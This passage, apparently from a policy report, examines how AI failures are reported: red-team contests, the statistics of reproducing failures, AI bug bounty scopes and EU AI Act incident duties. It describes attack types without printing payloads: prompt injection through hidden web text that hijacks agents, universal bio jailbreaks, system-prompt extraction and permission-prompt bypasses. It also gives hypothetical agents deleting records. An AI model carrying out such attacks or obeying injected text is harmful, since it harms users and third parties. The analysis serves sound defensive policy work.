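A denylist gives reporters a lot of freedom. Before the contest, the judges suggested in AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* picking any use, such as medical advice or planning a scuba dive, and measuring where the model was unsafe. They warned that the bar could be low, since even plastic bags carry suffocation warnings. Each successful report adds an item to the list, but the list is never complete because people keep finding new uses. Users are also exposed to each hazard until somebody reports it.

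An allowlist shifts work to the developer, who should have evidence that the model is safe for a use before listing it. McGregor and colleagues liken this to a *safety case*, the evidence that safety engineers assemble to show that a system is safe for a specific use in a specific context. An allowlist would also make reports easier to judge. If a developer lists "answering questions about train times" and states an error rate, a reporter knows which prompts to sample and can test whether the model's error rate is higher than stated. If the developer claims to support everything, the reporter has to guess which prompts would be representative.

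Neither an allowlist nor a denylist changes what the model does, and McGregor and colleagues accept that an allowlist does not prevent misuse. For a general chatbot, an allowlist would have to be enormous or contain entries as broad as "answering questions", which would exclude almost nothing. They think a combination is probably best. One version would use an allowlist for areas such as medicine and law, where mistakes can have serious consequences, and a denylist for everything else.

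### What later contests found

*Generative Red Team 3*, AI Village's announcement of a third event for DEF CON 2025, concludes that the first two events involved more people but produced findings in formats that developers struggled to use at scale. The organisers had also assumed that the tests behind OLMo's model card were accurate, then found that faulty tests could give false assurance. For the third event, they therefore offered bounties for finding errors or gaps in the tests. In June 2026, AI Village's website still described an online round as about a month away and gave no results.

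Other organisers continued to collect single successes. In a month-long contest run with the UK's AI Security Institute, Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, recorded 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models misbehave, of which 62,000 succeeded. The contest shows how many individual failures a motivated crowd can produce, but its success rate of about 3.4% is a poor measure of how often any one model fails, because it mixes beginners' failed guesses with experts' repeated use of whatever worked.

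OpenAI asked for more evidence in August 2025, when it offered $500,000 in prizes for new failures in its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The rules, set out in *Red-Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), allowed each team up to five findings and required experiments that others could reproduce. The contest attracted more than 5,900 participants and over 600 teams, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) by MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich. Durner, who won an honourable mention from the expert judges, reports in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* that his results varied a lot between runs and between the companies that hosted the model. Statistical tests led him to reject findings that had looked significant. He later discovered that he had used the wrong baseline for one comparison, which had reversed the direction of the effect.

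In January 2026 more than 80 specialists met in Singapore and tried to extract secret text from simulated AI apps, in English and languages of the region. A Cambodian team asked an app in Khmer, "Do you know things I don't know?" The app gave a harmless reply in one run and disclosed the secret in another. Based on cases like this, the *Challenge Report* (2026) from IMDA, the Singapore government agency that organised the event, concludes that one refusal is not evidence that a system is secure and that developers should repeat each test.

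The advice is sound, although the Khmer example was not purely due to chance. The prompts were identical, but the secret text differed between the two runs, and IMDA suspects that the unusual characters in the second text contributed to the leak. Anyone trying to reproduce that failure would therefore need the app's exact configuration as well as the prompt. Language also mattered, since the same participant needed one attempt with this question in Khmer and 58 in English. An engineer who checked a Khmer speaker's report in English might well have given up and closed it.

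### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a programme accepts only failures that occur at least half the time, as OpenAI requires in one of its bounties, and a reporter sees 10 failures in 20 runs of the same prompt. The best estimate of the failure rate is 50%, but the count could easily have been higher or lower by chance. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. Here it is √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or about 0.11. Going roughly two standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 70%, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time.

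So 20 runs are too few to show whether this failure meets the rule. If the true rate were 40%, the reporter would still see ten or more failures about a quarter of the time. If it were 60%, he would see fewer than ten about one time in eight, and the programme would turn away a valid report. He would need at least 15 failures in 20 runs for the whole confidence interval to lie above 50%. Measuring a rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 385 runs. A programme could instead state its rule as a count, such as "at least 10 failures in 20 runs". It would still misjudge some borderline cases, but the reporter and the developer would agree on whether the report had passed.

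Small samples are much better at exposing a claim that is badly wrong. If OLMo refused 90% of malicious requests, a fair sample of 20 would produce six or more answers only about 1% of the time, so a reporter who got six would have strong evidence against the card.

A developer may close a case after rerunning the reported prompt 100 times without a failure, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%. If the true rate is p, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% only when p is about 3%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives roughly the highest failure rate still compatible with them. By the same rule, showing that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 conversations takes about 300,000 clean runs.

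Failures that rare still matter for a popular product. The table is for a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, any of which could go wrong.

| True failure rate | Chance that 100 test runs include a failure | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 10 |

A tester who ran 100 conversations would almost certainly miss a failure that happens 1,000 times a day. Each user who encountered it would see it once and probably could not reproduce it.

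Most failures occur only with certain prompts, so their number also depends on how often people write such prompts. Suppose a system handles 100 million conversations a day. If one prompt fails half the time, but only one conversation in ten million contains anything like it, that makes five failures a day. If another fails once in 1,000 runs, but one conversation in 100 contains a similar question, that makes 1,000 failures a day. A rule that a prompt must fail at least 50% of the time admits the first and excludes the second. The rule is convenient for engineers, who can see the fault and check whether they have fixed it, but it is a poor guide to how many people a failure affects. Reporters can measure how often a prompt fails, but usually only the developer knows how common similar prompts are.

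Repeating a prompt shows whether that prompt fails reliably, but only new prompts can show whether the failure is general. Farley ran 20 prompts 25 times each. If ten had failed every time and the other ten never, treating the runs as 500 independent results would give a failure rate of 50% with an interval of 46% to 54%. But as evidence about other prompts of the same kind, the runs would amount to little more than 20 observations, and the interval would again be about 30% to 70%. This is presumably why the judges asked Shea-Blymyer for more prompts when he had already reported detailed statistics on eight.

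An average can hide this difference. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran 100 harmful requests at various temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The average success rate on a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts became much more spread out.

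Success rates aren't comparable between studies that count them differently. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time, an attacker who can try it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. One team might report 5% and another 92% for the same jailbreak on the same model, and both would be right. The rate over many attempts matters more for a jailbreak, because an attacker can keep trying, while the single-attempt rate is more relevant to someone who asks a medical question once and acts on the answer.

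Even the instructions given to testers affect the rate. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had an AI model generate 22,500 attacks on five other models. They varied only the attacking model's instructions, which they adapted from real contests. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. A report that gives a percentage should therefore include the prompts, the settings, the number of attempts and the test for a bad answer.

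Reporters can also mistake chance for a flaw if they test many ideas and submit the one that worked. If they test 20 ideas that make no difference, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work. They can reduce this risk by testing the promising idea again on fresh prompts before reporting it.

### When one output is enough

Some failures seem so grave that a single instance should be enough to report. If an agent deletes a hospital's patient records, the person reporting it should not have to show how often this happens.

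How much one case proves depends on what the developer claimed. A single bad answer does not contradict the claim that a model refuses 90% of malicious requests, but one genuine leak refutes the claim that it never shows one customer's data to another. Similarly, if a behaviour specification contains an absolute rule, any breach departs from it, however rare. A single output can also prove something about the system regardless of how often such outputs occur. If a chatbot recites a stranger's medical history and the details are correct, the system had access to information it should not have had.

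The judges at DEF CON had reasons to resist this argument. They received more jailbreaks than they could easily handle, many with harmful-looking output, and anyone who wants a bounty can call a finding grave. They sometimes had to work out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance, and a frightening recipe may be useless. Transcripts are also easy to fake when no one keeps a log. If a programme accepts a single output as sufficient in some cases, it should publish a short list of the harms that qualify, so that the decision does not depend on how alarmed the reporter feels.

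The developer should be the one to reproduce failures on such a list. A reporter who tries to reproduce a deletion may lose more files, and one who asks again for instructions to make a weapon may break the law or lose her account. The developer can rerun the case on a copy of the system where it can do no real harm, and may be able to search its logs for similar conversations. One transcript should therefore be enough to oblige the developer to investigate, even if a programme reserves its largest payments for people who demonstrate a pattern.

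Scoring is one way to combine rate with severity. In the gpt-oss-20b contest, judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 on each of severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and methodological insight. Sculley and colleagues do not say how to combine the scores, and the obvious methods give odd results. A catastrophic failure that affects very few people and that nobody can reproduce would score 10 for severity, 1 for breadth and 0 for reproducibility, a total of 11. A minor annoyance that affects millions and comes with a fully scripted demonstration would score 1, 5 and 5, which is also 11. Multiplying the scores instead would give the catastrophic failure zero. The reproducibility score also measures how easily others can rerun the demonstration, so a well-automated test of a very rare failure could get full marks.

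Expected harm, which is the number of times a failure happens multiplied by the harm each time, is a better measure in principle. A thousand wrong answers a day about capital cities would matter much less than a thousand wrong drug doses. But the reporter seldom knows how often a failure happens, and any figure for the harm would be partly invented.

A simpler rule would require less evidence for more severe harm. For death, irreversible loss or exposure of private data, one transcript would be enough. For serious but repairable harm, the programme might ask for three failures in 20 runs, which suggests a true rate of at least 5%. For everyday errors, it could require a failure rate clearly above the documented one, over a fair sample of 100 or more prompts. Reporters would then have a reason to exaggerate the harm, so triage staff would have to check the claimed severity first. They can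 often do that by reading the transcript, whereas checking a rate may take hundreds of runs.

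## Which behaviours developers accept in bug bounties

In their published bounty rules, developers rarely weigh severity against rate in this way. Most first ask whether an attacker could use the failure against somebody else, which excludes much of what ordinary users would call a failure.

### The rules of 2023

OpenAI's first bug bounty, opened in April 2023, paid for security faults in ChatGPT and its other services. Problems with the content of the model's responses were "strictly out of scope" unless they also affected security in a way the company could verify. As TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* explains, this ruled out reports that ChatGPT would tell people "how to do bad things". OpenAI's reason was that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked people to report them through a separate form so that its researchers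 could use them to improve the model.

That October, Google published more detailed criteria, which accepted some cases of most kinds of attack and excluded others.

| Kind of attack | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts | Hidden instructions that change a victim's account, or that affect decisions about a victim | Getting forbidden or false content in one's own session |
| Extracting training data | Sensitive, non-public information | Public or harmless information |
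| Inputs that cause a wrong output | Reliably fooling a security control | Errors with no feasible path to harm |
| Stealing a model | The exact design or weights of a confidential model | An approximate copy, or a model that is not confidential |

The same method of attack can appear on both sides of a row in the table, because Google decides whether to accept a report based on the attack's consequences. Google also excluded issues it already knew about, output that appeared to infringe copyright, and harmful uses "already possible with other tools".

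### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI now has two public bug bounties. The original had rewarded 409 security vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Pogorelec (2026) reports that exceptional critical findings can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI (2026) announced the second, the Safety Bug Bounty, in March. It covers abuse and safety risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Staff can move reports between the two programmes, so reporters need not classify them perfectly.

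OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty mainly covers agents. It accepts prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak the victim's sensitive information, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. It also accepts reports of OpenAI's agents performing forbidden actions on the company's own website at scale. For any other potentially harmful action by an agent, the reporter must show "plausible and material harm". The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade its account restrictions, such as bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's examples are jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine.

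The clause on other harmful actions is unusual because it does not mention an attacker. An accounting agent that prepares a large payment to the wrong supplier might qualify even if nobody tampered with it. OpenAI does not define "material", so a reporter cannot know in advance how large the payment would have to be.

Google's current programme dates from October 2025. Its managers admitted that under the old rules the scope for AI "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The new rules cover attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval or steal a model's parameters, among others. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* adds that prompt injections, jailbreaks and "alignment issues" are out of scope. Prompt injection is an obvious way to make an assistant alter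 somebody's account, which is in scope, so Google probably pays for the effect whatever the technique. An injection that only changes what the model writes would be a content problem, but one that makes the model delete a victim's files would be what Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists as a "rogue action".

Microsoft has paid bounties for faults in its Copilot assistant since October 2023. As of December 2024, it offered between $4,000 and $30,000 and excluded inaccurate or offensive replies, prompt injections whose effects reached only the attacker, and cases where the model merely appeared to run someone's code. The last exclusion is sensible because a chatbot can fabricate a convincing security breach. Parts of this scheme are still in use. *Microsoft、Dynamics 365・Power Platformのバグ報奨金を最大6万ドルへ* (三村, 2026) reports that Microsoft's bounty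 for two of its business products pays up to $30,000 for "inference manipulation", one of the categories described below.

Anthropic's policy of May 2026 limits its security bounty to infrastructure and code, and excludes model behaviour, including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic provides a separate email address for reporting these and asks for enough detail to replicate them.

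Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, runs 0DIN, a bounty programme for faults in other companies' models. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, as of June 2026, offers $500 to $1,000 for a "guardrail jailbreak", which gets a model to produce restricted content. The exclusions vary by model. Jailbreaks about illicit substances earn nothing if the model is Claude or Grok, but the entries for Gemini and GPT-5 have no such exclusion. 0DIN does not explain the difference.

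Here is how four of these programmes would probably treat some specific failures, taking Microsoft's rules as of 2024.

| Failure | OpenAI (safety) | Google | Microsoft | Anthropic (security) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on a web page makes an email agent forward a victim's inbox | Yes, if it works at least half the time | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| An accounting agent prepares a large payment to the wrong supplier by mistake | Possibly | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
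| A chatbot invents a court case | No | No | No | No |
| A jailbreak gets answers to almost any question about biological weapons | Only in a private programme | No | No | Only in a separate programme |

Anthropic's entry for the email agent is unclear because an agent's action does not plainly count as either a "response" or a fault in the code around the model.

### A victim other than the user

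Google and Microsoft both want a reported failure to have a victim other than the user who caused it. One reason is that computer security has always been largely about protecting people from one another. Another, more practical reason is that Google finds it hard to assess the impact of a jailbreak that affects only the user's own session (Brown and Jaycox, 2024, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*).

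This test works badly for the medical chatbot that gives an adult dose whenever a parent states a child's weight in pounds. The child is the victim, but nobody has attacked anything, and the wrong answer appears only in the parent's own session. Google and Microsoft would class the error as an inaccurate response. OpenAI might accept it under a clause for flaws outside its listed categories. It considers these case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A failure to convert pounds to kilograms might well meet the second condition.

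It makes sense to give little weight to what happens in "the user's own session" when the user is an attacker jailbreaking the model, because he affects only himself. But a rule written for that case also excludes complaints from customers who trust the answers they get in ordinary conversations.

A user's choices can also shift responsibility to the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode that lets it edit files without asking each time, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability, because the user turned the mode on. That is fair to a programmer who understands the risk, but it would be harder to defend for a product whose buyers mostly accept the default settings.

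OpenAI's 50% rule spares staff most of the work of investigating reports they cannot reproduce. Brown and Jaycox describe staff in this position who cannot tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the failure happens about once in a hundred attempts. But the rule can also exclude attacks that harm many people. If 100,000 agents read a page and text planted there hijacks 1% of them, the attacker has about 1,000 victims, yet a report of the attack would fall far short of the threshold.

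### Fixes, duplicates and old news

OpenAI objected in 2023 that bad answers are not discrete bugs, and its 2026 clause about discrete remediation steps reflects the same objection. Developers pay bounties for reports that engineers can act on, and a report that a model is somewhat biased gives engineers no obvious place to start.

But a reporter is badly placed to know whether a fix exists. For example, no outsider could have named a line of code that made GPT-4o flatter its users, yet OpenAI could fix the problem simply by withdrawing the update. It is better to leave this question to the staff who assign reports to teams than to make a known fix a condition of reporting.

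Developers also disagree about what counts as a fix. Microsoft's 2024 rules excluded faults it could address by changing only the documentation, but Anthropic pays $100, at its discretion, for a report that leads it to document a security risk. Developers also don't consistently require that a fault be fixable. Prompt injection seems no easier to eliminate than jailbreaks, yet OpenAI pays for reports of it when there is a victim.

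OpenAI and Google exclude harmful answers that are easy to find elsewhere. If harmful instructions appear on the first page of search results, refusing to give them protects almost nobody. But suppose a man gives a chatbot a woman's name, and it collects her employer, gym, street and children's school from separate public pages. He could have found each of these with a search engine, so a reviewer who applied the rule strictly would reject a report of this. Yet the chatbot combined them into a profile, which saved a potential stalker an evening's work. A better test would compare the whole answer with what the same person could have put together in the same time.

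A finding also has to be new to the company. Google's principle is "first reporter wins", and Anthropic and Microsoft also pay for the first report of an issue, although Microsoft may pay something for a later report that contains new information. In ordinary software, two reports are duplicates if one repair would fix both, and Anthropic similarly pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause. With a model, two differently worded prompts may exploit the same weakness or different ones, and people can't tell which by reading the prompts.

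The rule can seem harsh even for conventional faults. In May 2026 Anthropic was working on a general fix for ways to bypass Claude Code's permission prompt for running commands. It still welcomed reports of new bypasses but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the planned fix would cover them. A researcher could therefore be the first to find a bypass and still receive no reward, even though the fix was unfinished. Microsoft had a similar exclusion for patterns of fault that it was already trying to mitigate broadly. Without such rules, companies would pay repeatedly for reports of faults that a single fix would resolve.

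Paying only the first reporter also discourages duplicate reports, which are useful when the failure is a wrong answer. Five hundred reports of the same wrong drug dose would be good evidence that the error is common, which no single reporter can show, but the rule gives people no reason to send the other 499.

### How Microsoft grades severity

In August 2023 Microsoft (2023) extended the scale it uses to grade software vulnerabilities to cover AI, so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss a fault's impact in the same terms. It divided AI vulnerabilities into three categories. *Inference manipulation* means steering a model's individual responses without altering the model. *Model manipulation* means interfering with its training. *Inferential information disclosure* means using a model's answers to work out something about its training data, its design or what other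 people have typed into it.

The grades in the following table come from the version that Microsoft had published by November 2024.

| What the attacker can do | Grade |
|---|---|
| Take another user's data or act with that user's privileges, with no action by the victim | Critical |
| Do the same, but only if the victim clicks on something | Important |
| Corrupt the training of a model that makes decisions about other users or shows them content | Critical |
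| Corrupt the training of a model that affects only the attacker | Low |
| Copy a confidential model by studying its answers | Critical |
| Reconstruct confidential records from the training data | Important |
| Confirm that a particular confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |
| Influence what the model writes | Content-related issue |
| Make the model reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to it | Not in scope |

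The Copilot bounty paid $30,000 for a high-quality report of a Critical fault and $12,000 for a low-quality one. Reports of Important faults earned between $4,000 and $12,000, so a low-quality report of a Critical fault earned as much as a high-quality report of an Important one. Moderate and Low faults earned nothing.

These grades depend mostly on what the attacker gains and how little the victim has to do. This suits data theft but gives some odd results elsewhere. Suppose a clinic trains a model only on the records of its patients with HIV. Anyone who can confirm that a neighbour's record was in the training data has learned the neighbour's diagnosis. Microsoft would rate this Moderate and pay nothing, unless the reporter persuaded staff to treat it as inferring a sensitive attribute, which is rated Important.

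Microsoft's treatment of content-related issues is more troubling. Hidden text on a web page could make an assistant give users a fraudster's telephone number when they ask for their bank's. The victim is someone other than the attacker, and she may lose her savings by ringing the number, even if the fraudster has no access to her account. But the fault gets no severity grade, because the attacker has only influenced what the assistant wrote, without taking data from it or performing a privileged action through it. Microsoft assesses it separately under its principles for responsible AI.

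The companies largely agree that extracting a system prompt does not qualify by itself. Google's 2023 criteria accepted extraction only when the prompt contained sensitive information. 0DIN lists a price of $100 for system prompt extraction but marks it "N/A" for every model on its list.

### Why most jailbreaks earn nothing

Brown and Jaycox give three reasons for Google's exclusion of jailbreaks:

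- They usually affect only the user's own session, so their impact is hard to assess.
- It is hard to recognise duplicates, and therefore to say who was first.
- There may be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, and stopping them all may be impossible.

The point about sessions does not hold for every jailbreak. If someone gets real help with a weapon, it does not matter that the conversation took place in their own account, because other people are at risk. The point holds much better for the typical submission, in which a model says something rude or repeats what is already online.

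Duplicate reports are a problem for a scheme that pays the first reporter, but a developer could pay on a different basis. At DEF CON, for example, the larger rewards were for showing a general failure. The unlimited supply of jailbreaks is a harder problem. Companies pay for bugs in ordinary software without knowing how many remain, but repairing one usually removes it for good. Training a model to refuse one version of a request may leave countless others that work, so if Google offered a fixed price per jailbreak, it would have to pay for as many as people were willing to report.

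Brown and Jaycox acknowledge on Google's behalf that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and that researchers consistently asked for a wider scope. They promised to reconsider the rules and to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, including how to classify their impact. Google's October 2025 programme still excluded jailbreaks. By then the company's position, quoted in SecurityWeek, was that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues".

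People who find jailbreaks can sometimes be paid elsewhere, through 0DIN or through contests. Gray Swan, for example, relaunched a contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### Universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for one kind of jailbreak, the universal jailbreak, in programmes that people must apply to join. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* defines a universal jailbreak as a general technique that reliably gets a model to break policy whatever the prompt. A narrow jailbreak depends on the details of a particular question. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful questions about biological threats and free access to a model protected by its current safeguards. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, depending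 on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

OpenAI's criterion has been closer to pass or fail. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions on biology and chemistry, from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation. It offered $25,000 to the first person to do this and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the test to five questions and covered the model in only one product. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this campaign a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

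This design avoids most of Google's difficulties. The developer decides in advance which harm it cares about by choosing the questions, and graders can assess the answers against a fixed list. There are presumably far fewer universal jailbreaks than narrow ones, so duplicates should be rarer and each finding should be more useful to engineers maintaining the safeguards.

A prompt that usually works can still fail a test that requires it to succeed on every question, and the risk grows with the number of questions. If a prompt succeeds on each question 90% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of clearing n questions in one pass is 0.9ⁿ, or about 59% for five questions and 35% for ten. Entrants who can try again will do better.

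A strict test also gives every question the same weight. A jailbreak that reliably got an answer to only the most dangerous of the ten questions would fail, even though an attacker with one purpose needs only one answer. OpenAI may give smaller awards for partial success, which reduces this problem. These programmes also don't accept universal jailbreaks that help with fraud or stalking but not biology.

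Anthropic's maximum reward for universal jailbreaks has risen from $15,000 in its first programme to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* and $35,000 at present. Universal jailbreaks may have become harder to find, or developers may now fear them more, but the prices alone don't show which.

Participants in both companies' programmes must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement bars them from revealing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even ones it has already dealt with. In 2023, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, criticised a similar restriction in OpenAI's original bounty. She told TechTarget that issues the company chose not to fix could still be a serious risk and that the public should know about them. Secrecy is easier to justify for a working method of extracting information about biological weapons than for an ordinary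 software fault, but it is less clear why it should last after the method has stopped working. Google, whose attitude Brown and Jaycox sum up as "we buy bugs, not silence", asks reporters only for reasonable notice before they publish.

### What 264 companies accept

The large developers are not typical of the industry. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, took 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for any published way to report a vulnerability. They searched the main bounty platforms, a register of security contacts, the web and the companies' own sites. They found nothing for 96 companies (36%). They collected 168 policies from the rest, but only 48 companies, 18% of the full sample, mentioned AI risks.

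The researchers then recorded which failures these 48 companies accepted or excluded. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely. The table shows how many times the policies included or excluded some of the main kinds of failure.

| Failure | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
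| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, so a few companies could change the results. Even so, companies are clearly more willing to accept failures that have an equivalent in ordinary software. When they explained an exclusion, they most often said that the reporter had shown no real impact or that the behaviour was to be expected. Others said they could not reproduce the problem, considered the risk low or had no way to patch it.

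Most of the 264 companies had no stated position on AI reports. Piao and colleagues call 46 of them "proactive" because they say which AI issues they want reported, though some offer no reward. Another 115 have a policy that does not address AI. The remaining 103 are classed as "restrictive", but only seven explicitly refuse AI reports, and the other 96 have no reporting channel at all. Companies with no stated position do not always refuse to act. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had no rule about AI vulnerabilities but had repaired one in which a prompt injection let an attacker run code.

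Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 1,130 entries in the AI Incident Database and 359 academic papers on AI security and safety. About 320 of the incidents involved companies whose policies mentioned AI. Of these, 26% concerned discrimination and toxic content, 25% failures and limitations of AI systems, and 15% misinformation. Both the policies and the papers were mostly about technical attacks, but the companies had been slow to follow the research. The first paper on copying a model through its answers appeared in 2016, but the first companies to explicitly accept reports of this, Google and Microsoft, did so in 2023.

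Some of this mismatch comes from the sources. Journalists supply much of the database and are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a quietly repaired leak, while the papers came from security conferences, which focus on technical attacks. Many incidents would also make poor bug reports, because a convincing fake video may come from a tool that worked as its developer intended. But the gap is probably at least partly real, because several developers state that they exclude false and harmful answers. The study predates Google's current programme and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. OpenAI's bounty has widened the range of failures that reporters can be paid for, mainly those involving agents, but neither company has started paying for hallucinations.

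### Feedback buttons and the failures left over

Defenders of a narrow scope can cite Google's first year, when it received just over 140 reports about generative AI. About one in six led a product team to make a change, a similar rate to that of its other bounties. A narrow programme can evidently produce results as useful as those of programmes for conventional software. Clear exclusions also help researchers avoid spending time on findings that nobody will pay for.

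Piao and colleagues offer another argument for the exclusions. A spell-checker will correct the spelling in an abusive or false letter, and nobody could report that as a bug. On this view, people expect AI companies to prevent more kinds of harm than other software companies. The argument has some merit, but a spell-checker does not write the letter, whereas a chatbot can supply the falsehood itself. In that case, the chatbot seems more like a faulty calculator.

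The case against limiting bounties to security flaws is that nobody is paid to receive reports of the failures people encounter most often. Bounties also influence what skilled people choose to look for. If reporting a way to steal data through an assistant earns $15,000 and showing that it regularly misstates drug doses earns nothing, more skilled people will look for ways to steal data.

Developers say they accept reports of these failures through other channels. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) direct complaints about content to the feedback function inside each Google product. They reasonably argue that this function records details, such as the user's context and the model version, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and correct it through training. Reporters often lack this information, and a bounty form cannot collect it. Microsoft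 also had a separate route for offensive replies, and Piao and colleagues found eight companies that sent AI issues to a form, an in-app function or a special address outside their bounties. None of the eight offered a reward through these channels.

A feedback button suits a report of one bad answer, because it is attached to the conversation in which the answer appeared, but it is much less suited to a systematic flaw. Someone who has run 20 legal questions 25 times each, and found that a chatbot regularly invents precedents, has evidence spread across many conversations. She also has no attacker or stolen data to show a bounty programme. Of the channels described here, Anthropic's email address for model issues would probably suit her best, since she could attach a spreadsheet of her results. But Anthropic's bounty policy offers no payment for reports sent there, and its promise to acknowledge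 a submission within three business days covers vulnerabilities and does not clearly extend to these reports.

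## Harms that the law requires developers to report

Developers can exclude any failure from their bounty programmes, but laws in the European Union, California and New York require them to report certain events to the government. The laws define these events by the damage, such as a death or a wrecked power station, mostly regardless of whether there was an attacker or whether engineers can repair the fault. They give the public no new way to report failures, so they do not help the woman with a spreadsheet of invented precedents.

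### The four harms in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act's Article 3(49), a malfunction or other incident counts as a *serious incident* if it leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of four kinds of harm. Article 73 sets the reporting deadlines, which run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident. The middle column of the table comes from the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

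| Harm | The Commission's draft reading | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Serious harm includes an injury that puts someone in hospital, or a psychological disease that prevents day-to-day functioning | 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as power or water supplies | Includes destroying equipment that takes years to replace, or losing records that nobody can reconstruct | 2 days |
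| Infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights | Only significant infringements on a large scale | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Includes damage that leaves property unfit for its purpose, or contamination of natural resources | 15 days |

The Act does not define "incident", but the Commission's draft describes one as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. A malfunction is a failure to work as intended or to perform as well as the technical documentation states. Both descriptions resemble the definition of a flaw as a departure from the developer's intent, and like that definition, they fail to cover harm done by design. For example, a credit-scoring system that rejects everyone from certain neighbourhoods because its developer built it that way is working as intended. Yet the Commission lists this kind of exclusion among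 its examples of reportable infringements, so it evidently does not mean to exempt such harm.

The word "indirectly" covers harm that reaches the victim through another person's decision. The Commission asks whether the harm would probably not have occurred in the same form without the incident. For example, if a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it and chooses the wrong treatment, the duty to report still applies. The Commission would exclude harm that results from "wrong, unexpected use", but not harm from misuse that the company could reasonably foresee. More than two thousand court cases have involved hallucinated material, so a chatbot's developer would find it hard to argue that it could not foresee a lawyer failing to check a citation.

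The clause on fundamental rights is the hardest to apply. Each of the other clauses requires a death or a "serious" harm, but this one covers any "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Read literally, it would make a single discriminatory refusal of a loan a serious incident. To spare authorities reports that call for no action, the Commission proposes to count only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights). A recruitment system that excludes women would qualify, but Mata's brief would not, because it affected only one plaintiff. The Commission gives no number for "large scale", so cases between these two remain uncertain.

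For property, the Commission does give a number. Damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The percentage alone gives odd results. A robot that does €1 million of damage to a building bought for €30 million stays below the threshold, while one that smashes a €10 vase exceeds it. Officials would presumably dismiss the vase, because the Commission also wants monetary value taken into account.

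Other EU laws cover much of what remains. If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, the AI Act requires its provider to report only infringements of rights, the vaguest of the four clauses. The provider reports deaths and injuries under the rules for medical devices, so it would probably report the misread scan, the Commission's leading example of indirect harm, to a medical regulator. The Commission applies the same division to AI in critical infrastructure and to financial firms that already have reporting duties.

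### Who reports, and by when

The duty falls on the *provider*, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market under its own name. The provider normally reports to the authorities of the country where the incident happened. If it also developed the general-purpose model inside the system, it usually reports to the EU's AI Office instead.

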